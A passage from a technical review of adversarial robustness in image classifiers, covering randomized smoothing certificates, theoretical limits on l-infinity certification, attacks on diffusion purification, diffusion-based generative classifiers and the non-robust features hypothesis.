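The diffusion denoiser helps most at small radii, but at large radii it does worse than networks trained specifically for smoothing. It reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a standard accuracy of 82.8%, much higher than that of earlier certified classifiers. Some of the gain comes from using large classifiers trained on extra images.

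### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Progress since then has been modest. A denoised image differs slightly from a clean one, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to classify accurately despite the difference. This improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7% at a radius of 0.75 and by 3.8% at 1.0, which the paper reports as the best results at those radii.

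*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses the choice of σ, the noise level. Strong noise is needed to certify large radii, but it reduces the share of images certified at small ones. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, a diffusion denoiser with σ = 0.25 certified 57% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, the figures were 32% and 19%.

Their method therefore picks σ separately for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so a second smoothed network makes the choice and certifies that it stays the same within some radius. The final certified radius is the smaller of that radius and the classifier's own. One system is then useful over a wider range of radii, but it isn't the best at each one. On ImageNet it certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1.0, while a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% and 52.4%. At radius 2.0,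 the new method certified 17.0% and the fixed version certified none.

Another line of work gets certificates without noise. If a network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning its output never changes by more than its input does, a clear lead for one label guarantees that small changes to the input can't overturn it. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such a network from layers that preserve distances by rotating, shifting or reflecting their signals, and scaled it to two billion weights. The certificate is exact and takes a single pass through the network.

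On CIFAR-10, the best version of LipNeXt had a standard accuracy of 92.7% and certified 81.7% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser had already certified 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. The difference is greater on ImageNet, where LipNeXt certified 22.4% at a radius of 1.0 and the diffusion denoiser 54.3%. The smoothed classifiers benefited from extra training images and need thousands of passes per image, but they certified the most images in this comparison for ℓ2 changes of this size.

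### Why the certificates don't reach 8/255

The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is much harder to certify. It allows an attacker to move an image up to 1.74 in straight-line (ℓ2) distance, so an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover every allowed change. At σ = 0.25, this requires p to be within about 2 trillionths of 1.

Demonstrating such a p would take about four trillion noisy copies, all classified correctly. Carlini and colleagues could process 825 copies a second on one graphics processor. At that speed, certifying a single image would take about 150 years.

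Stronger noise lowers the p required, and with σ = 1.0, 96% is enough. But the noise then has a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white. At this strength, the smoothed classifier that Sun and colleagues tested labelled only 48% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, even with a diffusion denoiser. It certified 7.3% of images at a radius of 1.75. Choosing the noise separately for each image, with some retraining, raised this to 8.8%.

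For comparison, the 2024 record-holder on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so the smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy may be higher than 8.8%. The certificate also covers a ball that includes many changes outside the ℓ∞ budget.

Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 distance, so researchers looked for another kind of noise that suits ℓ∞. Three papers from 2020 proved that changing the noise can't help much.

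*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest argument, which applies the √d gap for linear classifiers to smoothing. If the base classifier compares the sum of all d pixel values with a threshold, an attacker who raises every value by ε matches the typical effect of independent noise once ε reaches σ/√d. This holds for any noise distribution, since only the variance matters. A certificate has to hold for every base classifier with the same vote shares, including this one, so its ℓ∞ radius can't be much larger than σ/√d.

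With p₁ and p₂ for the vote shares of the two leading labels, the exact bound is:

ℓ∞ radius ≤ σ/(2√(2d)) × ( 1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂ )

For σ = 0.25 and a vote of 99% to 1%, the theorem allows a certified radius of at most about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2/255 on ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Gaussian smoothing certifies 2.7/255 on CIFAR-10. At that noise strength, the theorem therefore leaves a little room for improvement on CIFAR-10 but rules out certifying the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

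Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. They proved that certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier requires noise whose variance grows in proportion to d, the number of pixel values in the image, for at least 99% of those values. With Gaussian noise and p = 0.99, certifying a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a σ of about 0.75, or 191 brightness steps. They also showed that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius is close to the best that smoothing can do.

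In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) let the noise differ from image to image and still found the same limit, of the order of 1/√d, for any method that uses only the probability of each label. Their theorem assumes that the noise leaves some way to tell apart any two images at an ℓ∞ distance of 1 or more. They call this assumption very mild, but two such images may differ in only one pixel value, which a classifier of photographs doesn't need to notice.

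Cohen and colleagues pointed out that large photographs can tolerate more noise than small ones. Doubling a photograph's width and height without adding detail doubles √d, but averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can also double and the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same. High resolution alone therefore need not make ℓ∞ certificates worse. A CIFAR-10 image has few pixels to average over, so noise of σ = 0.75 hides most of the picture.

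Yang and colleagues mention that collecting more information about the base classifier than its label probabilities might get around the limit. An existing method that does this was about 100 times slower.

### Diffusion purification

Purification offers no guarantee but aims to resist attacks that use the full ℓ∞ budget in practice. Nie and colleagues proposed the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022. It adds enough noise to hide the attacker's perturbation but not what the picture shows, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, most of which also add a little fresh noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

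DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Adversarial training reached that level only in 2023. But two later evaluations with better gradients put DiffPure at 46.84% and 45.83%, close to the 44.04% of the first adversarially trained network from 2017.

The early tests went wrong because purification makes gradients hard to calculate. Calculating them exactly means working back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, so attackers used approximations. One of these, BPDA, assumes that a processing step leaves the image unchanged. It works well on blurring or JPEG compression because these barely alter an image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers make large changes even to clean images, so the approximation doesn't resemble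 the real defence.

Attackers have since found ways to get the exact gradient, for example by storing only some of the intermediate images and recalculating the rest when needed. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes a method that keeps memory use constant however many steps the purifier takes. As with other randomised defences, the attacker also has to average gradients over many random draws.

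Such attacks still take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) first attacked a diffusion purifier with gradients that turned out to be no more useful than random noise. It then ran 100 steps of PGD on a weaker version of the purifier with only nine denoising steps. This second attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors and lowered the estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%.

The amount of noise a purifier adds also affects how robust it looks. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that heavy noise lowers standard accuracy because the denoiser reconstructs the picture badly, while light noise leaves the purifier easy to attack. The paper attributes the second effect to the shorter denoising process, which makes gradients easier to compute. If so, some of the benefit of a longer process was gradient masking, which a more patient attacker can overcome.

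Later attacks were more effective. Kassis and colleagues published the collapse under correct gradients, described earlier, in 2025. Talluri notes that it extended to versions that purify an image several times and take a majority vote. Their toolkit, DiffBreak, also has an attack that makes smooth changes, which a denoiser tends to leave in as part of the picture. *TARO* (2026), which presents a rival purifier, reports tests in which DiffBreak reduced both a version of DiffPure and single-step denoising to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

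That score of zero isn't comparable with scores at 8/255, because the attack uses a perceptual measure to limit changes to the image and sets no ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit. It also doesn't contradict the certificates for single-step denoising, which cover only small ℓ2 changes and apply to a vote over thousands of noisy copies.

New purifiers keep appearing, often with weak tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences and that PGD averaged over random draws is more effective. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that its scores can be compared with those of adversarial training. It also tests on only 512 images per dataset because the attacks are slow, so accuracies near 50% have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

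### Does purification remove the perturbation?

Purification was supposed to work by adding noise to wash out the perturbation, then using a denoiser to recover the original image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested this by giving the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use. The purifier still added noise, but the attacker could now predict it. Under this attack, the purifiers showed little ability to remove perturbations. Their robustness had come mainly from randomness that kept the attacker from finding the best direction of attack.

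*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* supports this with maps of how purifiers respond to small changes in different parts of an image. The purifiers mostly weakened or redirected the changes and seldom restored the original image.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* also proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations as well as random noise as a remedy. That would bring back the extra computation of adversarial training, which purification was supposed to avoid.

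### What this means for the noise explanation

Smoothing is good evidence that a classifier's errors on noisy images matter for robustness. A theorem links the two for smoothed classifiers, and better denoisers have led to larger certified radii, as the theorem implies. However, the theorem would hold whatever causes adversarial examples in ordinary networks, so the success of smoothing doesn't show that sensitivity to noise causes them.

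The failure of purification is consistent with the noise explanation, even though a good denoiser makes a classifier much more accurate in noise. The half-space formula predicts that attacks will still succeed. Even if a purified classifier made only one error per 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.25, its nearest error would be about 0.77 away, and the 8/255 budget lets an attacker move up to 1.74, more than twice as far.

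A better objection is that robustness at 8/255 doesn't seem to require such extreme accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors of an adversarially trained network were further away than its accuracy in noise implied. People probably depart from the formula even more. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people label about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, but it is hard to believe anyone could label 99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under random noise of 191 brightness steps. If they can't, human vision gets its robustness from something other than resistance to random noise, and a classifier might be able to do the same.

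## Would generative classifiers be more robust?

Another explanation is that the weakness comes from discriminative training, which almost every classifier described so far uses. Several groups have reported that generative classifiers, which learn what images of each class look like, are harder to fool. The results on handwritten digits are encouraging. On CIFAR-10, a plain generative classifier built from a diffusion model keeps about 36% accuracy at 8/255. An ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero, but adversarial training had already reached 44% in 2017. A higher result, 75.67%, depends on an extra processing step that other researchers do not seem to have attacked.

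### What discriminative training leaves open

Discriminative training rewards a network for giving the right label a high probability, and the network can use any cue that separates the classes. If every bus in the training set stood on a grey road, a network could lower its loss by checking for grey and ignoring wheels and windows. An attacker would then only have to change the grey to fool the network.

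The training loss also doesn't measure how the network behaves where there are no training images, which is nearly all of the space. The network still labels every point there, often with high confidence, because its probabilities have to add up to one. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network gave the digit 1 a probability of at least 90%. This worked on both an ordinary network and the adversarially trained one from Mądry and colleagues, and the resulting images were unrecognisable.

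A generative classifier has to account for every pixel value. To give an image a high probability under "bus", it needs to find the features that buses have, so an attacker should have to make the picture look more like another class. If the image is improbable under every label, the classifier can reject it.

### Deep Bayes

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's deep Bayes classifier uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce images from a short code (64 numbers for a handwritten digit). To classify an image, the classifier tries ten codes per label and estimates how probable the image is under each label.

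On digits, deep Bayes was generally harder to fool than discriminative networks without adversarial training. But its accuracy still fell to between 1.5% and 9% under a version of PGD with momentum that could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the usual limit for digits. The adversarially trained network keeps about 88% accuracy at that limit.

The fully generative versions got fewer than half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images right, so Li, Bradshaw and Sharma tested them on telling airplanes from frogs. They attacked only images that all their models had classified correctly. With changes of up to 0.05, or about 13/255, the best version kept 83.9% accuracy under PGD. With changes of up to 0.1, it kept 65.6% under PGD but only 37.6% under the momentum attack, so PGD had failed to find many adversarial examples.

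They also tested for gradient masking. Attacks without access to the gradients did worse than attacks that used them, which suggests the gradients were informative. Rejecting improbable images worked less well. On airplanes and frogs, it failed to catch successful attacks at 0.1, even though the changes were visible.

### Analysis by synthesis

Schott and colleagues trained a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. To classify an image, their classifier uses each autoencoder to generate the closest match it can find. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. It then picks the digit with the best match, after penalizing unusual codes.

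This design comes with a guarantee. Let a be the distance from the image to the best drawing of the right digit, and b the distance to the best drawing of any other digit. Changing the image by a length r can increase a by at most r and reduce b by at most r. Leaving aside the penalty for unusual codes, the label therefore stays the same as long as:

r < (b − a)/2

The guaranteed ℓ2 distance averaged 0.69, provided the search finds the best drawings. In practice, attacks needed a median change of 2.3.

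The table gives accuracy under the strongest of many attacks. The last column allows the attacker to change 12 pixels by any amount.

| Model | Standard accuracy | ℓ2 up to 1.5 | ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
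| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network is strong only against the kind of change it was trained on. Analysis by synthesis resists two of the three kinds. Its adversarial examples often look like something between two digits, as the explanation predicts. Its good ℓ∞ result depends on rounding, which alone raises an ordinary network's accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 0% to 64%.

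Schott and colleagues could not calculate exact gradients because the classifier searches for codes, and they acknowledged that this might give it an unfair advantage. To compensate, they used attacks with estimated gradients, attacks that need no gradients, and an attack designed for this classifier. But they could not scale the classifier up. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it was only 54% accurate on unaltered images.

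### Why success on digits did not carry over

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) offered a reason for the poor accuracy on photographs. A generative model is trained to make its training images as probable as possible, which is equivalent to compressing them into as few bits as possible. Knowing which of ten labels applies saves at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per image. A CIFAR-10 image takes roughly 10,000 bits, so a model that ignores the label can do almost as well in training as one that uses it.

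Their generative classifier was a flow, a network whose steps are all reversible, so the probability it assigns to an image can be computed exactly. It scored 96.9% on digits but only 56.8% on CIFAR-10. Adding an ordinary classification loss raised the CIFAR-10 score to between 83% and 84% but made the model slightly worse at predicting images.

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the classifier together with a detector that rejected improbable images. A gradient attack adapted to fool both succeeded on at most 6% of CIFAR-10 images. The boundary attack, which uses only the model's outputs, starts from a real image of another class and moves it towards the target image while the classifier still assigns it the other class and the detector still accepts it. This attack succeeded on all the CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ2 change of at most 0.13, about a quarter of the usual limit, but never succeeded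 on digits.

The difference lies in the images between classes. Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. For digits, only 0.5% of pairs had every blend pass the detector. For CIFAR-10, every blend passed, even though the detector was strict enough to reject about a fifth of real test images. An attack on CIFAR-10 could therefore move an image from one class to the other without being detected.

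They also placed handwritten digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. The classifier still read 98% of the digits correctly, but its probabilities behaved as they had on CIFAR-10, and it no longer assigned blends low probabilities. Plain digits are an unusually favourable test for generative classifiers because most of their pixels are easy to predict once the label is known, whereas the label "cat" leaves open the animal's pose, position and surroundings.

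### A nearly perfect model can still be fooled

A better generative model might close those gaps, but Fetaya and colleagues proved that even a nearly perfect one comes with no general guarantee. Their proof constructs an artificial dataset with two classes, A and B. With example numbers for 3,072 dimensions, it works like this:

1. Nearly all members of A lie in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.01. One in a million lies inside radius 1.
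2. Nearly all members of B lie between radius 2 and radius 3. One in a billion lies inside radius 1.
3. The model is exactly right about B but spreads A evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01. This is almost correct, since only about 5 parts in 100 trillion of that ball's volume lie inside radius 1.
4. Inside radius 1, A is really a thousand times as common as B. In the model, B is almost 20,000 times as common as A.
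5. An attacker can move almost any member of A inwards by about 0.01. The model then confidently labels it B and rates it as more probable than before, so a detector has no reason to reject it.

About half of all the data can be attacked in this way. The proof shows that an accurate model of the data need not be robust, but it does not show that real photographs are arranged like this. A generative classifier could still be robust in practice, and finding out will require experiments with better models.

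### Classifying with a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate far better images than the models in those early tests. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) turned one into a classifier for CIFAR-10 by comparing how well it predicts added noise under each label, as outlined earlier. For each class y, they compute E(y), a weighted average of the squared prediction errors over every noise level used in training, and pick the class with the smallest E(y).

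The comparison works because the average error limits how improbable the image can be under the label:

log p(x|y) ≥ −E(y) + constant

If the two sides are close, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label, assuming that all classes are equally common:

p(y|x) = exp(−E(y)) / Σₖ exp(−E(k))

Chen and colleagues derived the diffusion model with the smallest possible error, and AutoAttack could not fool this ideal classifier on any test image. But the ideal model has memorised the test images as well as the training images, and it favours the class whose memorised examples are closest to the input. An altered test image is closest to its own original, so the 100% score is almost guaranteed and is little evidence of robustness on images the model has never seen.

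The method is slow because, with 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, it takes 10,000 passes through the network. One image took 9.76 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 0.01 seconds for an ordinary network. Using fewer noise levels hardly affected standard accuracy but greatly reduced robust accuracy. With a modified network that predicts the noise for all ten classes at once, the full method, including the extra step described below, took 1.43 seconds. *ADBM* (2024), which presents a competing purifier, estimates that Chen and colleagues' method needs several hundred times as much computation as its own.

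More classes make the problem worse. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) tested a diffusion classifier on 100 ImageNet classes. It needed about 100,000 times as much computation per image as a ResNet-50, a common discriminative network, and was slightly less accurate (90.3% against 91.9%).

*Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (Mei, Dong and Xu, 2025) trains a small diffusion model to turn every image into one of several fixed patterns, one per class, which avoids a separate run for each class. Mei, Dong and Xu report better robustness with less computation. But their model learns to map images to labels and does not estimate how probable the image is, so its success would not show that generative classification works.

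### Where the 75.67% comes from

Chen and colleagues' full method first adjusts each image so that the diffusion model finds it more probable, without using any label. It takes five small steps and may move each pixel value by up to 8/255. This is a form of purification, and the diffusion classifier then labels the result. The scores below are for 512 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
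|---|---|---|
| Earlier generative classifier, score-based | 95.04% | 0% |
| Earlier generative classifier, energy-based | 92.90% | 8.20% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% |
| Adversarially trained network | 93.36% | 70.90% |
| Adjustment step, then a conventional network | 87.89% | 71.68% |
| Adjustment step, then the diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% |

The adjustment step raises the diffusion classifier's score by about 40 points and brings a conventional network to nearly the same score. Most of the 75.67% therefore depends on how well that step withstands attack.

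There is some reason to doubt this robustness, which may depend on randomness. Each adjustment uses one randomly chosen noise level. When Chen and colleagues averaged over all the levels instead, a conventional network behind the step kept only 2.34% robust accuracy. The two versions differ mainly in the amount of randomness. Chen and colleagues argue that randomness smooths the classifier's output and so makes it truly harder to fool. However, randomness can also just hide the direction of attack, as it did in diffusion purification. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports that DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 16.8% once an evaluation controlled for its randomness.

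Randomness matters less when the diffusion classifier labels the images. In versions without the faster network, the method scored 73.24% with the averaged adjustment and 80.07% with the random one. Chen and colleagues also found that repeated runs gave nearly identical gradients, and that averaging them over up to ten runs did not help the attack.

But identical gradients can all be wrong in the same way. The main attack used BPDA, which ignores the adjustment step when it calculates the gradient. Chen and colleagues compared this shortcut with the exact gradient and found that the classifier's accuracy was almost the same (69.92% and 69.53%). They compared them only on a version with one adjustment step, because the exact calculation took too much memory for five. The shortcut may be less accurate with more steps.

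No outside group appears to have published an attack on the complete five-step method. The sample was also small, so the score of 75.67% on 512 images has a margin of error of almost four points. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) tested a classifier based on the image generator Stable Diffusion, and it too used only 1,024 of the 10,000 test images because of the computation required.

One of Chen and colleagues' broader results also looks too good. They tested an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Conventional adversarially trained networks kept at most about 5% accuracy, while the diffusion classifier kept 93.55%, exactly its accuracy without an attack. The classifier may resist such changes very well, but the attack may also have been unsuited to it, since it didn't lower accuracy at all.

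### Is it the generative model or the denoising?

The diffusion classifier's robust accuracy of 35.94% without the adjustment step is more trustworthy, because AutoAttack can use the classifier's gradients directly and these vary little between runs. When Chen and colleagues trained the modified diffusion network with the ordinary classification loss, it reached 82.48% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. This is good evidence that the training goal matters and that their attack could break a network of this design.

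However, a classifier can be generative without being robust. The score-based classifier in the table had no robustness, even though it uses a model closely related to diffusion and also compares p(x|y) across labels. It differs in that it calculates these probabilities by integration instead of averaging denoising errors.

Recent comparisons on other kinds of difficult image have also had mixed results. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) studied shortcuts, which are cues that go with a label in the training data but not elsewhere. They found that diffusion-based and autoregressive generative classifiers achieved the best results on five standard image and text benchmarks where the test data differ from the training data. They attribute this to the fact that generative classifiers have to learn all the features of an image, including the ones that really indicate the label, which a discriminative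 network can skip.

Chen, Inouye and Gao found no such general advantage. Their own autoregressive classifier converts an image into a sequence of 680 symbols and multiplies the probabilities of each group of symbols given the previous ones. They took classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object. The diffusion classifier got 53.7% right, a ResNet-50 45.5%, the autoregressive classifier 34.0% and a flow model 14.6%. All but the ResNet-50 are generative, so they suggest that the diffusion classifier's advantage comes from learning to remove noise. But the models also differ in design and size, and the comparison did not include adversarial attacks.

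The autoregressive classifier's probabilities were sensitive to tiny changes. Adding slight noise to its internal representation of an image changed 69% of the symbols, although the reconstructed picture looked almost the same. Averaging over several noisy versions raised the classifier's accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3%.

A diffusion classifier already averages over many noisy copies of an image, much as randomized smoothing does, and this may account for some of its robustness. It would also fit the finding that using fewer noise levels hurts robust accuracy most, though Chen and colleagues attribute that to a worse estimate of the image's probability. Averaging can't fully explain the robustness if the network with 0% robust accuracy classified images by the same procedure.

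Certificates allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, adapted the diffusion classifier to label noisy images directly. The adapted classifier certified more than 80% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and more than 70% at 0.5, compared with 79.3% and 65.5% for Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoiser followed by a discriminative network. The generative approach seems to add a few percentage points, though the two systems differ in other ways and the gain applies only to small ℓ2 changes.

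Some researchers have tried to get the same benefit with less computation by combining generative and discriminative classifiers. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma applied deep Bayes to features from a discriminative network, which kept standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at around 90% and made the network harder to fool. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also adds a generative part to existing discriminative networks and reports that white-box attacks succeed much less often.

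*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) instead trains a small discriminative classifier on the internal signals of a diffusion model. Huang and colleagues report that one such classifier scored 46.0% under AutoAttack but only 17.3% when the attack averaged its gradients over random draws. Building a discriminative classifier on what a diffusion model has learned about images therefore gives it little protection by itself.

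Training to remove noise is the best-supported explanation for the diffusion classifier's reported advantage, and it accounts for robust accuracy of roughly 36% at 8/255. The adjustment step adds the rest of the reported 75.67%, but randomness and weak attacks remain plausible explanations for that gain. Discriminative training can't be the whole cause of adversarial examples, since the 2024 record-holder is a discriminative network with 73.71% robust accuracy.

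## Do classifiers rely on real patterns that people cannot see?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that adversarial examples come from faint patterns in photographs that predict the correct label but may mean nothing to a person. On this account, ordinary training uses these patterns because they raise accuracy, and attackers can reverse them with a tiny change to the image. Experiments show that such patterns exist and that standard attacks exploit them, but some adversarial examples have another cause.

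The theory also offers a reason why classifiers make so many errors on noisy images, a question the noise explanation left open. Ilyas and colleagues expect random noise to obscure faint patterns first, so a classifier that depends on those patterns would do badly.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They shift and scale each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

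E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[ minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even for γ = 0. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3. If an attacker can lower it by 0.1 on every image, the average is still 0.2 and the feature is robustly useful. If the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the average becomes −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong label.

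A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and picks a label from the sign of the total. Ordinary training gives weight to any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training distinguishes between the two kinds, because a feature that the attacker can reverse increases the loss.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether non-robust features are real, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images in which only those features matched the labels:

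1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a wrong label and use PGD to find a small change (an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5) that makes the network give that label.
3. Store the altered image with the wrong label. A person would see, for example, a normal picture of a dog labelled "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

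If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the new one would learn nothing useful about real cats. In fact it did far better than chance, which is about 10%:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine broad ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

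The last row is the strictest test because every dog gets the same wrong label. A network could fit that training data by learning what dogs look like and attaching the wrong name, but it would then mislabel nearly every normal test image. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label to 43.7% of test images and the next class's label to 16.2%, so it had learned more from the invisible changes than from the objects people see in the images.

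Ilyas and colleagues repeated the test with perturbations made against an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool. The new network labelled only 5.8% of test images correctly and gave 65.5% the label of the next class. The test's result therefore depends on what the perturbations contain, not on the procedure.

The theory also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Networks trained on similar photographs learn the same faint patterns, so reversing those patterns affects all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those images.

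### Removing the fragile patterns

The second experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and recorded the signals g(x) in the layer just before its output. For each training image x, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same signals:

minimise over x′: ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

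The new image x′ keeps the label of x. It should contain the features the robust network uses. Any other features come from the random starting image, so they don't match the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they rebuilt the images using an ordinary network's signals.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
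|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The third row shows that changing only the data can make a network more robust. This is evidence that adversarial examples don't come entirely from the network's design or the training method.

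However, the robustness is modest and doesn't extend to the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and measured 2.0% robust accuracy at that budget, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. It also found that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, so the experiment had not cleanly separated them from robust ones.

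### Why accuracy and robustness might conflict

If fragile patterns help a classifier, giving them up should lower its standard accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for an artificial dataset with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

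With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the numbers work out as follows:

1. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy.
2. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time.
3. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its sign is right 99.87% of the time, so an accurate classifier will rely on it.
4. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 (twice η) can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average is now right only 0.13% of the time.
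5. The same budget moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign.

No classifier can get around this by combining the features more cleverly. After the attack, the strong feature usually points to the true label and the weak ones to the other. Unaltered data contain exactly the same combination in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. A classifier that trusts the strong feature in these conflicts is right in 95% of attacked cases and wrong in 5% of unaltered ones. Each percentage point of standard accuracy that it gives up can therefore gain at most 19 points of robust accuracy. For a standard accuracy of 1 − δ, the theorem is:

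robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard and robust accuracy. More training data can't remove this trade-off, because the limit holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a smoother version in which the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud. The best ordinary classifier gives each feature the weight μ/σ², where 2μ is the distance between the class averages and σ² is the variance. Robust training replaces the variance with a larger one:

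σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

The constant λ gets smaller as the perturbation budget grows. The adjustment hardly matters for features that vary a lot, but it greatly reduces the weight of faint, consistent ones. Suppose one feature has μ = 1 and σ² = 1, and a fainter one has μ = 0.2 and σ² = 0.01. The ordinary classifier gives the faint feature 20 times as much weight as the other. It is 98.7% accurate, but an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.25 lowers its accuracy to about 50%. With 1/λ = 0.1, the faint feature gets only 1.7 times as much weight. Standard accuracy falls to 90.8%, while accuracy under the same attack rises to 80%.

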